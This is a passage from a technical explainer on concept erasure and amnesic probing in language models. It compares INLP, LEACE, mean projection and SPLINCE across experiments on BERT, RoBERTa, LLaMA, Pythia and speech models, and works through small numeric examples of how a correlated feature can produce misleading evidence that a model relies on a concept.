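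To make probes use every copy of the grammatical information in a vector, Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of each vector while training the probes. Using these probes to edit the grammatical structure encoded in the vectors changed the answers of a BERT model trained for question answering, whereas edits guided by ordinary probes had shown no effect. Amnesic probing is less likely to miss a copy than an edit based on a single probe, because INLP keeps training new probes until they fail. It should remove any copy that a linear probe can read, but a copy in some other form might survive.

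### When the erased concept is the model's own answer

The phrase-boundary experiment can't independently check whether boundary information survives erasure, because BERT outputs a word rather than a boundary. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) built a test that allows this kind of check. They used sentence pairs in which one phrase replaces another, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but "I do not own an animal" implies "I do not own a dog". The correct answer depends on only two features, the relation between the two phrases and whether the surrounding context reverses the direction of the implication.

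One model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, answered 79.8% of the pairs correctly. Erasing either or both of the features that determine the answer changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. By the logic of amnesic probing, the model used neither feature. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered a linear probe's accuracy at predicting that answer from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model still answered 78.2% of the pairs correctly.

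The model could only have done this if the answer was still in the edited vectors. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's final layer as linear. If so, that layer was a linear probe that could still recover the answer, and the erasure was incomplete. If the layer was not linear, it may have used information that the probes could not detect. Either way, the null result doesn't show whether the model needed the answer. In another version of RoBERTa, the same edit lowered performance by 16.5 points, so the test does not always fail.

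Jiang reports a similar case in a four-layer network that tracks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In one run, INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer. A new probe then scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network solved the task as well as before. The erased concept was again the answer, and no later layer could have recomputed it from other parts of the string, so it must have remained in a form that the output stage could still use.

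Rozanova and colleagues suspect that false null results are especially likely for concepts with few labels, because INLP removes so few directions from a large and redundant representation. Removing the same number of random directions did not harm their models either, so the random control could not reveal the problem. They point out that this also casts doubt on Elazar and colleagues' null results for concepts with few labels, such as phrase starts.

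Mnestic probing, named from the Greek word for memory, reverses the erasure test. Erasure replaces $h$ with $Ph$, whereas mnestic probing replaces it with $(I - P)h$, which keeps only the directions that INLP would have deleted. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both edits, removing a subspace to test whether it is necessary and keeping only that subspace to test whether it is sufficient.

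Restoring the directions for the correct answer, or those for the two features combined, raised the models' accuracy sharply and much faster than restoring random directions. So one of the RoBERTa models could use information in directions that it could also lose almost without harm, as one would expect if the representation held redundant copies of that information. Restoring the directions for the feature that describes the surrounding context did not raise accuracy clearly faster than restoring random ones, and Rozanova and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the models use that feature.

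The reverse test also needs a random control. Keeping just three random directions sometimes preserved a model's full accuracy and sometimes destroyed most of it, so the recommended control is many random subspaces of the same size rather than just one.

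## Do the findings hold when less is removed?

Elazar and colleagues deleted 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase coarse parts of speech, although 11 would have been enough. If BERT's accuracy fell mainly because of the other 253, a smaller edit should lower it much less. Two groups have since rerun amnesic probing with smaller edits in place of INLP. BERT still got worse at predicting words in both reruns, but the size of the drop and the layer that mattered most depended on the edit.

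### The layer where part of speech matters

*LEACE* repeated the test with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time and letting the later layers run on the edited vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the representations by 360, but a linear probe could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE lowered the rank by only 17. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar contrast when the erased concept is whether a model's answer is correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, linear probes on five language models still scored between 0.58 and 0.75, while removing a single direction with R-LACE brought them to about 0.5, the score for guessing.

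The two edits also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Erasure with INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while erasure with LEACE did little harm before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that the effect of part of speech on word prediction is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP's peak at layer 6 is hard to attribute to the concept because the edit removed so much else. Elazar and colleagues' original experiment also supports layer 11, even though it used INLP. The second INLP experiment, which peaked at layer 6, is the outlier, and this suggests that INLP's layer-by-layer results can change with details such as the set of tags.

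*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern for negation. It applied LEACE at each layer of BERT and measured how much the edit reduced the distance between paired sentences that differ only in negation. The distance shrank by 3.2% at layer 3 and by 9.9% at layer 11, while random edits matched for variance changed it by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence, because the distance between vectors can change without changing the model's predictions.

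### Three erasers on the same test

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the whole protocol, including both controls, with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They tested only dependency labels, fine parts of speech and coarse ones, because the data for Elazar and colleagues' other three concepts was unavailable. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, respectively. The other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12, one per label. Each edit had its own random-direction control. With the target word visible, unedited BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly.

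| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three concepts. Erasing dependency labels or fine parts of speech did less harm than deleting random directions, so these results give no reason to think that BERT uses either concept. The result for fine parts of speech overturns an earlier finding by Elazar and colleagues that erasure did much more harm than random deletion. They had removed 585 directions, but the rerun needed 765.

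However, failing this control is not evidence that BERT doesn't use the concepts, because the test compared a badly damaged representation with an empty one. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deletes everything. The resulting accuracy, 4.67%, is exactly what Elazar and colleagues measured with an empty representation. INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them only lowered the measured rank from 739 to 110.

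Removing many dimensions can still be informative if the task needs only a small part of the space. Jiang trained the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, then used INLP to remove 256 of their 768 dimensions. The models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, but less than 3% when 256 random directions were removed instead. When Pythia had to track the nesting depth of brackets, it lost 42% under the random control, and the contrast between INLP and random removal was much weaker.

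With mean projection and LEACE, all three concepts pass the comparison with random deletion. Random deletion lowered BERT's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all of each drop is specific to the erased directions. Compared with the random control, LEACE lowered accuracy by 6.9 points for dependency labels, 23.1 for fine parts of speech and 3.8 for coarse parts of speech. Mean projection lowered it by 14.5, 28.5 and 7.2 points, respectively.

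But the effect of erasing coarse part of speech is much smaller than it first appeared. It was the clearest positive result in the original experiment, where erasure reduced performance by 28 points more than random deletion did. The difference was 17 points in the INLP rerun and less than 4 with LEACE. Most of the original effect must have come from removing directions that INLP did not need to remove to defeat linear probes. Much of it probably came from losing information other than part of speech, although some of those directions may have encoded part of speech in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

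The smaller edits also allow a fairer comparison between concepts. In the original experiment, erasing the concepts that required the largest deletions always did the most harm. Here, dependency labels and fine parts of speech required edits of nearly equal size (41 and 45 directions). Erasing fine parts of speech with LEACE still did more than three times as much harm, a difference that the size of the edit cannot explain.

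The accuracy of new probes did not always fall quite to chance. For dependency labels, they scored 14.33% after either mean projection or LEACE, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the most common label and 9.73% after INLP. For fine parts of speech, the two smaller edits also left probes about three points above chance. Neither edit would have met Elazar and colleagues' stopping rule, which allowed a margin of one point. These results don't contradict the class-means theorem, which guarantees nothing about accuracy or new data.

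Mean projection and LEACE left almost the same amount of information for probes, but LEACE did less harm to BERT. BERT's accuracy was 3 to 7 points higher after LEACE, so the choice between them does matter for a frozen network.

Hiding the target word gave the same pattern. BERT's accuracy was 56.98% before any edit, and LEACE lowered it to 48.20% for dependency labels, 37.60% for fine parts of speech and 50.44% for coarse ones. Accuracy stayed above 56% with the random controls. INLP again lowered accuracy less than its random control did for dependency labels and fine parts of speech.

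Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for different types of word after erasing coarse parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points, from 88%, but left accuracy on verbs and particles unchanged. INLP lowered accuracy on determiners by 79 points, on verbs by 10 and on particles by 44. Mean projection and LEACE, the smaller edits, preserve the most convincing part of the original result, the large loss on small grammatical words, and do much less harm to other words. Some of these categories must be tiny, since 4 extra errors in 9 words would produce the 44.44-point drop on particles.

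The gold-label control gave these accuracies:

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| Mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

Adding the true dependency labels after INLP did not fully restore BERT's performance, so INLP had destroyed something else as well. After the smaller edits, recovery was almost complete for every concept. The gain from adding the labels, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues emphasise, exaggerates the labels' contribution, because adding them required a change to the output component that alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero. After mean projection for dependency labels, for example, accuracy was 0.24% with that change and 79.49% in the main test. The final scores are more meaningful than the gain, although retraining alone may account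 for part of the recovery.

These figures come from single runs. The researchers say that other runs gave similar results, but they did not repeat every experiment equally often.

### Erasing at every layer

Later layers can rebuild a concept that has been erased from only one layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, LEACE erased a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent from one layer, but the measure was nearly as readable as before within a single attention step.

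Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, erases the concept at every layer. This is impractical with INLP, because the accumulated damage reduces a language model's output to gibberish. With LEACE, the procedure is:

1. Run the text through the network as far as the first layer and fit an eraser to the vectors there.
2. Apply the eraser, then pass the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

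Fitting all the erasers to the unedited network and switching them on together would be simpler, but it can leave the concept readable. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and one layer represents nouns as $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, equally often, and verbs as $(-1, 0)$. The class means differ only in the first number, so LEACE sets it to zero for every word. The next layer copies the first number and takes the absolute value of the second.

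In the unedited network, this next layer would produce $(1, 1)$ for every noun and $(-1, 0)$ for every verb. An eraser fitted there would remove the direction of the difference, $(2, 1)$. In the edited network, the layer instead produces $(0, 1)$ for nouns and $(0, 0)$ for verbs. The difference is now $(0, 1)$, and removing its component along $(2, 1)$ leaves

$$(0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{5}(2, 1) = (-0.4, 0.8).$$

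A new probe could still separate nouns from verbs perfectly. An eraser fitted to the edited vectors would remove $(0, 1)$ and succeed. The example also shows how a concept can return after linear erasure. The first edit gave nouns and verbs the same mean but left them with different spreads, and the absolute value turned that difference back into a difference in means.

In the experiments, fitting in order took up to 500 gigabytes of storage for the vectors between layers. Recomputing the vectors each time would avoid this, but computation would then grow with the square of the number of layers.

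*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. It fitted the erasers on about four million words and word fragments and measured the effect on about four million more. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The random control also acted on every layer. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that predicts each word or fragment only from how common it is, without using context.

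| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

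The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That seems right for the LLaMA models, since random deletion had no measurable effect while LEACE more than doubled the loss. The Pythia results are harder to interpret because in three of the four models, LEACE raised the loss above that of the frequency baseline, which ignores context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the topic and the preceding words, so these edits probably disrupted other processing too.

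*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checks for this kind of disruption. It scrubbed syntactic information from transformers trained for translation and semantic parsing, then tested whether their vectors could still support word-for-word translation from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly. A comparable test for the Pythia models would need a task that does not depend on part of speech.

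### The effect depends on the eraser

LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL) both achieve linear guardedness, but scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and by 2.55 with SAL. *LEACE* attributes the gap to collateral damage and points out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

The LEACE figure may also differ from the true effect. Even the smallest edit can remove other information that the model uses, which would overstate the concept's importance, or miss nonlinear information about the concept, which would understate it. The measured loss is therefore the effect of one particular edit, and different erasers will not all give the same value for how much the model relies on part of speech.

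An experiment on a newer model shows an even larger disagreement. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 30 pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped, which flipped the correct answer. Deleting a direction derived from differences between paired questions reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two questions in each pair by 96.3%. LEACE reduced it by 21.6%, less than the 31.7% from deleting a direction derived in the same way from nonsense questions. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect.

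The model's distinction between the questions seems to depend almost entirely on the concept when tested with one eraser, but the other, LEACE, has no more effect than a control. The first eraser has a built-in advantage because it deletes the direction that captures how the vectors for paired questions differ. Deleting that direction late in the network brings the vectors together, whatever the difference between them represents. LEACE targets the label for the correct answer and can leave other differences between the questions in place.

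### Tests on recent language models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged its vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among those averages. They then deleted the leading directions at one early layer and, for comparison, deleted the same number of random directions.

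The deletion had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that it impaired a specific ability, because general damage would have made the other predictions worse too. Deleting only the leading directions does not make all the class means exactly equal, but this matters much less when the edit changes the model's behaviour than it would if the behaviour had stayed the same.

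Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested whether speech language models, which take in audio and answer in text, depend on an internal transcript. The study covered Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. It used LEACE to erase information about the spoken words at nine layers at once, both while the model processed the audio and while it wrote its answer. The main version removed 159 dimensions to erase the identity of the first word, and the control removed 159 random dimensions.

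On a task with four possible topics, Ultravox's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 0.0% after erasure and to 78.9% after random deletion. On a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 0.0% after erasure and to 84.6% after random deletion. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy also fell to 0.0% on both tasks after erasure. Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary for the models' performance.

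The drop is too large to support that conclusion by itself. A model that could no longer use the transcript but could still answer would get about half of the positive-or-negative questions right by guessing. The models scored zero, so they had probably stopped producing usable answers. The erasers may have caused this directly, since they also acted on the words the models were writing. The random control doesn't rule this out, because random directions are unlikely to coincide with the ones a model needs to write text.

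The results also varied widely with the definition of text. When the erasers targeted the sequence of characters in the audio, Ultravox still scored 63.8% on the positive-or-negative task. When they targeted only how often each character occurred, it scored 19.4%. Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.0% and 35.5%. Billa attributes this to differences in how the two models encode speech. The number of dimensions removed did not reliably predict how far the score fell. Removing two dimensions, for pitch and energy, lowered Ultravox's score to 70.4%, while removing 159 random ones left it at 84.6%.

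An edit can also be too small, or fitted to the wrong data. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to remove the language of a maths problem from four open models. With eleven languages, ten directions should be enough for exact linear erasure, but the guarantee does not extend to new data. They found ten directions using one set of problems and deleted them from the vectors for another set. In three of the models, the original probes' accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, but new probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

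*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) deleted a direction in Qwen3-4B that distinguished good from bad announcements. This changed 8.2% of the model's actions, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction. But the difference between its behaviour after good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction influenced the model's actions but was not necessary for the model to respond differently to good and bad announcements.

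Punglia and colleagues found that an edit can seem to improve performance. On Qwen2.5-7B, they weakened the language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the last ones. The setting that raised accuracy most, from 62.8% to 65.8%, also made the model switch languages more often, and the share of answers that were both correct and in the language of the question fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

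## What happens when the concept is correlated with something else the model uses?

Even the smallest edit that stops linear probes from predicting a concept has to remove whatever helps them predict it. In the biographies dataset, occupation helps predict gender, because some occupations are mostly female and others mostly male. Hiding gender from every linear probe therefore removes some information about occupation too. That can harm a classifier that uses only occupation, and amnesic probing would then wrongly suggest that the classifier needed gender.

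Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue mathematically in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP is prone to this error. They also produce it deliberately by erasing concepts from classifiers they had trained not to use those concepts.

### Why a probe uses features it does not need

Researchers already knew that a probe will use a correlated feature if doing so raises its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use one even when doing so does not raise its accuracy. In their setting, the representation has two separate parts, $h = (h_p, h_m)$. The features in $h_p$ change when the concept changes in the input, and the model uses those in $h_m$ for its own task. A linear probe can predict the concept perfectly from $h_p$ alone.

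The proof is about max-margin probes, such as the linear SVMs that INLP usually trains. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. The best probe that uses only $h_p$ has weights $w_p$. If the task features could separate the two concept labels among just the examples closest to this probe's boundary, then the max-margin probe gives the task features some weight.

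To see why, let $u$ be a direction in the task features that separates the closest examples, and tilt the probe slightly towards it:

$$\alpha\,(w_p \cdot h_p) + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\lVert w_p \rVert\,(u \cdot h_m).$$

The weights have the same length as before. When $\alpha$ is just below 1, the first term barely shrinks, and the second moves each of the closest examples away from the boundary by more than enough to make up for this. The other examples are far enough away that this small tilt doesn't bring them inside the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin.

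Suppose INLP is used to remove gender from two-number representations. The first number encodes gender (positive for women) and the second encodes occupation (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons). The training data has female nurses at $(1, 1)$, male surgeons at $(-1, -1)$, female surgeons at $(2, -1)$ and male nurses at $(-2, 1)$. A probe that uses only the first number always predicts gender correctly, with a margin of 1. But a probe with weights $(2, 1)$ is also always correct and has the widest possible margin, $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$.

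INLP projects out $(2, 1)$, which replaces the second number with

$$0.8h_2 - 0.4h_1.$$

Before the projection, the score of a frozen occupation classifier that uses only the second number didn't depend on gender, but now it does, which makes the classifier unfair. A female nurse at $(3, 1)$ now gets a score of $-0.4$ and is misclassified as a surgeon, while a male nurse at $(-2, 1)$ gets 1.6 and is still classified as a nurse.

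Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the first round of INLP always damages the task features. Usually it mixes them with the concept features. If the probe gives the concept features no weight, the projection removes part of the task features and leaves the concept untouched. Later rounds cannot repair the damage, and enough of them can destroy everything in the representation.

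When the concept has a single feature, the max-margin probe uses the task features only if the condition on the closest examples holds, so correlation alone does not guarantee that the probe will use them. The theorem does not cover LEACE, because LEACE doesn't train a probe. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other methods based on probing classifiers fail in similar ways.

### Erasing a concept from classifiers that ignore it

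To test INLP, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each one on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help with the task. One classifier, built on RoBERTa, predicted whether one sentence in a pair from the MultiNLI dataset contradicts the other. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions, so they trained this classifier only on pairs without these words.

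They then froze the classifier and used INLP to erase negation. They fitted INLP to several versions of the data, which differed in how often the contradiction and negation labels matched, meaning that an example had both or neither. A match rate of 50% means no correlation. Since the classifier had learned its task without negation, erasing negation should have made no difference.

On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation. Kumar and colleagues found similar results with two sets of tweets. In one, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the other, the task was to classify sentiment, and the concept was the author's race. In both, accuracy ended below 60% whenever there was a correlation. Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would have counted as evidence that the classifier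 used the concept.

This happened because, with correlated data, the probe predicted negation from the features for contradiction, and INLP deleted those features. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, the probe scored about 50%, so it found no sign of negation in the vectors. Its accuracy rose in line with the match rate once the two were correlated.

Two details of the experiments on real text weaken the result a little. Each probe was trained for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, so it may have relied more on the most prominent features than a fully trained probe would. Fine-tuning had probably made the task features the most prominent. A classifier trained without negation words might also still be sensitive to them, because RoBERTa had already learned about negation.

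Kumar and colleagues avoided the second problem by using a synthetic dataset. Each sentence consisted of ten random words, and the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen". The concept was sentence length, which they controlled by adding the word "pad" ten times. They could therefore change a sentence's length and directly measure how much the classifier's prediction changed.

INLP eventually reduced this classifier to 50% accuracy at every match rate, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. The theory of correlated features does not explain why accuracy also fell to 50% with no correlation. One possible reason is that the experiment ran for 20 rounds, whereas the stopping rule in amnesic probing would have ended it once a new probe was close to chance.

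Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to fall can leave a classifier that depends on a concept the original ignored. At a match rate of 80%, accuracy first fell in the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure. Retraining the classifier's last layer after every round reduced this shift to about 10% at the first drop in accuracy. Even with retraining, accuracy eventually fell by more than 20% on all three datasets tested when the match rate was above 80%.

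Adversarial training of the whole network has a related problem. On MultiNLI, it lowered the accuracy of probes for negation only to about the match rate, because the features for contradiction still predicted negation that well. Kumar and colleagues note that a probe accuracy at this level does not show whether the concept's own features are gone. To find out, they compared the model's accuracy on examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words, with the accuracy of a classifier that ignores negation. Adversarial training reduced the model's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. It also made a classifier that had ignored negation start using it.

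### Two features that agree 80% of the time

The problem can have causes other than the tilted probe, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a representation $h = (p, m)$ contains two numbers, the concept $p$ and the task label $m$. Each is 1 or $-1$ equally often, and they agree 80% of the time. The model's classifier reads only $m$, so it is always right and never uses $p$.

In this case the max-margin probe for $p$ is correct, with weights $(1, 0)$. All four combinations of $p$ and $m$ occur, so giving $m$ any weight would narrow the margin. The first round of INLP deletes $p$ and leaves $m$ alone, which is what a researcher would want. But a new probe can still predict $p$ from $m$ with 80% accuracy, so INLP continues and deletes $m$ in the second round. The classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

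Even a perfect probe does not prevent the error. INLP stops only when probes fall to chance, and they cannot do so until it has deleted $m$, the feature that the classifier uses.

LEACE keeps part of $m$. The covariance between $p$ and $m$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the LEACE formula gives

$$(p, m) \;\longrightarrow\; (0,\; m - 0.6p).$$

The classifier now receives $m - 0.6p$ in place of $m$:

| $p$ | $m$ | Share of examples | Score before | Score after LEACE |
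|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

After the edit, a classifier that never used $p$ gives different scores to examples that differ only in $p$. Whether its answers change depends on its decision threshold. If it answers "yes" to any positive score, its answers stay correct, though most become less confident. If it answers "yes" only to scores above 0.5, it gets every example with $p = m = 1$ wrong, even though both thresholds gave the same answers before the edit. Accuracy falls to 60%, and all the errors are on examples with $p = 1$, so a researcher would reasonably suspect that the classifier had been using $p$.

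No other linear eraser can hide $p$ and leave $m$ intact. The class means differ along $(1, 0.6)$, so any linear edit that achieves linear guardedness must send that vector to zero. The only weighted sums of $p$ and $m$ that remain are multiples of $m - 0.6p$. Mean projection, for instance, keeps the same mixture at a different scale.

LEACE also does not bring every linear classifier to chance accuracy here. The average of $m - 0.6p$ is zero for both values of $p$, so the representation is linearly guarded. But $m - 0.6p$ always has the same sign as $m$, and the sign of $m$ matches $p$ 80% of the time. Reducing every linear classifier to chance accuracy would require deleting $m$ entirely.

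A bank that wanted to hide gender might accept losing part of $m$. But a researcher testing for reliance wants to know whether changing $p$ while holding $m$ fixed would have changed the original model's output. It would not have, although the drop in performance suggests that it would.

### What the controls miss

Elazar and colleagues, who invented amnesic probing, anticipated this objection. They warned that probes "can rely on arbitrary features that happen to correlate with the gold label", urged caution about causal interpretations, and said that the information INLP removes only approximates the abstract property. Ravfogel later agreed that INLP and R-LACE are based on correlation rather than causation, and that the subspace INLP finds can differ substantially from the true one, but maintained that the methods are effective in practice. Even if they erase a concept effectively, a drop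 in performance is not good evidence that the model relies on that concept when it is correlated with something else the model uses.

Elazar and colleagues designed the gold-label control partly to deal with correlated properties. In the 80% example, INLP removes both features, so a retrained classifier that receives $p$ can at best predict that $m$ equals $p$, which gives 80% accuracy rather than the original 100%. The shortfall shows that the edit removed something other than the concept. On its own, the gain from 50% to 80% would misleadingly make $p$ look important.

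The control does not catch LEACE's error. A retrained classifier that receives $p$ can compute

$$(m - 0.6p) + 0.6p = m$$

and return to 100% accuracy. Performance fell when the concept was missing and recovered fully when it came back, exactly as if the classifier had used it. Recovery is perfect because the representation contains $p$ exactly. If a probe could only estimate the concept, LEACE would subtract a multiple of that estimate, and the true labels would not restore $m$ exactly.

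The random-direction control wouldn't help either. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with $m$, so deleting it does little harm. Erasing a concept correlated with $m$ does more harm, whether or not the model uses that concept.

Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors, without the labels, is more informative. In the example, the retrained classifier could move its boundary from 0.5 to zero and be right every time, which would show that it didn't need $p$. Retraining works this well only because $m$ has two values. If $m$ varied continuously, subtracting $0.6p$ could lose information that a classifier without $p$ could not recover.

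In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments erasing parts of speech from BERT with LEACE, random deletion did almost no harm, and the true labels restored nearly all of BERT's accuracy. We would expect both results if BERT uses part of speech, but we might also see them if it uses a correlated feature. One candidate is word frequency, since determiners and conjunctions are among the most common words in English. An edit that disrupted BERT's information about word frequency might also make it replace "and" with a rarer word such as "rotate".

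These results don't show that BERT ignores part of speech. Kumar and colleagues prove a matching result for the model's own classifier, which may use the concept's features even when the task features are sufficient. Correlation therefore makes both real reliance on the concept and false evidence of it more likely, and a researcher can't tell which has occurred from a drop in accuracy alone.

Kumar and colleagues recommend a more direct check, running the eraser on a classifier that does not use the concept. If the classifier then starts using the concept, researchers should not trust the eraser. The check requires a classifier known not to use the concept, and nobody has a version of BERT that is known to ignore part of speech.

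### Balanced data

The most obvious remedy is to fit the eraser on data without the correlation. In the 80% example, a researcher could select equal numbers of examples with each of the four combinations of $p$ and $m$. The covariance between $p$ and $m$ would then be zero, and both INLP and LEACE would delete $p$ and leave $m$ untouched. The classifier's accuracy would stay at 100%, and the researcher would correctly conclude that it did not need $p$. The MultiNLI experiment supports this, since the classifier avoided the collapse when the two labels were uncorrelated.

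The drawback is that a probe trained on the original examples could still predict the concept $p$ from $m$ with 80% accuracy. This is acceptable for a test of reliance, because the probe is using $m$ rather than the concept's own feature. But the researcher has to check that the probe's accuracy is at chance on balanced data, and the erasure may be inadequate for someone who wants to keep the concept out of future decisions.

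A related remedy is to train each INLP probe on a single occupation, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with the biographies. If $m$ is 1 for every example, a probe cannot use it to predict $p$. In the 80% example, this version of INLP would delete $p$ and then stop.

Ravfogel and colleagues also used this version in the experiment on tweets, where it worked less well. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on balanced data, and by 4, 15 and 17 points when one dialect made up 60%, 70% and 80% of the happy tweets.

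Some of that loss probably came from real reliance on dialect. Before erasure, the classifier scored 8 points higher on the most skewed data than on the balanced data, so dialect may have contributed about that much. Erasing only dialect should then have lowered the score by about 8 points rather than 17, which suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment. One explanation is that writers of the two dialects use different words to express happiness. Such words help predict both sentiment and dialect, and looking at happy tweets alone does not remove that correlation.

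Balancing the task label leaves any other correlated feature unbalanced. A researcher could balance those features too, but would need labels for all of them and examples of every combination. For some features, the necessary combinations hardly exist. Nearly every "the" is a determiner, so no selection of English text can separate the word from its part of speech.

### Keeping the covariance with the task

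Another approach is to accept the correlation and try to protect the main task. SPLICE, a variant of LEACE that Holstege and colleagues published under the name SPLINCE, does this. They prove that it makes the smallest change that both erases the concept linearly and keeps the features' covariance with the task label. They also report that it beat other erasers on two tests of gender bias, including the biographies, because it did less damage to the main task.

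In the 80% example with $m$ as the task label, the two conditions leave only one possible edit:

$$(p, m) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m - 0.6p}{0.64}\,(0.6,\; 1).$$

The second number is the same mixture that LEACE produces, multiplied by about 1.56. Examples with $p = m = 1$ now score 0.625 instead of 0.4, which puts them back above the boundary at 0.5, and the frozen classifier's accuracy returns from 60% to 100%. SPLINCE has corrected the overall strength of the task signal, which LEACE had weakened.

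SPLINCE has not separated the task from the concept. Examples with $m = 1$ score 0.625 if $p = 1$ and 2.5 if $p = -1$, so a classifier that ignored $p$ before the edit depends on it afterwards. A boundary at 0.7 would produce the same errors as it does with LEACE. A newly trained linear classifier without regularisation would gain nothing from SPLINCE over LEACE, since it could enlarge the score itself by using larger weights. SPLINCE benefits frozen classifiers and those whose training penalises large weights.

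SPLINCE can also hide a classifier's reliance on the concept. Suppose a different classifier predicts the task label from the first number, $p$, and is right 80% of the time. It depends entirely on the concept. LEACE sets the first number to zero, and accuracy falls to 50%, which correctly reveals the reliance. SPLINCE replaces the first number with a positive multiple of $m - 0.6p$, which always has the same sign as $m$. Accuracy rises to 100%, and a researcher would conclude that the classifier never relied on $p$. This happens because SPLINCE preserves the link between each feature and the task, which here means putting task information from $m$ into the first number. That is useful for building a fair classifier, but it invalidates a test of necessity.

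SPLINCE protects only what the researcher has labelled. If a model also depends on an unlabelled feature that correlates with the concept, preserving the covariance with the task label does not keep that feature intact. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) note in *MANCE* that the other concepts in a representation are usually unknown, which makes it hard to specify what an eraser should preserve. For a language model that predicts the next word, these concepts could include almost any property of the text.

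## What information about the concept remains after linear probes fail?

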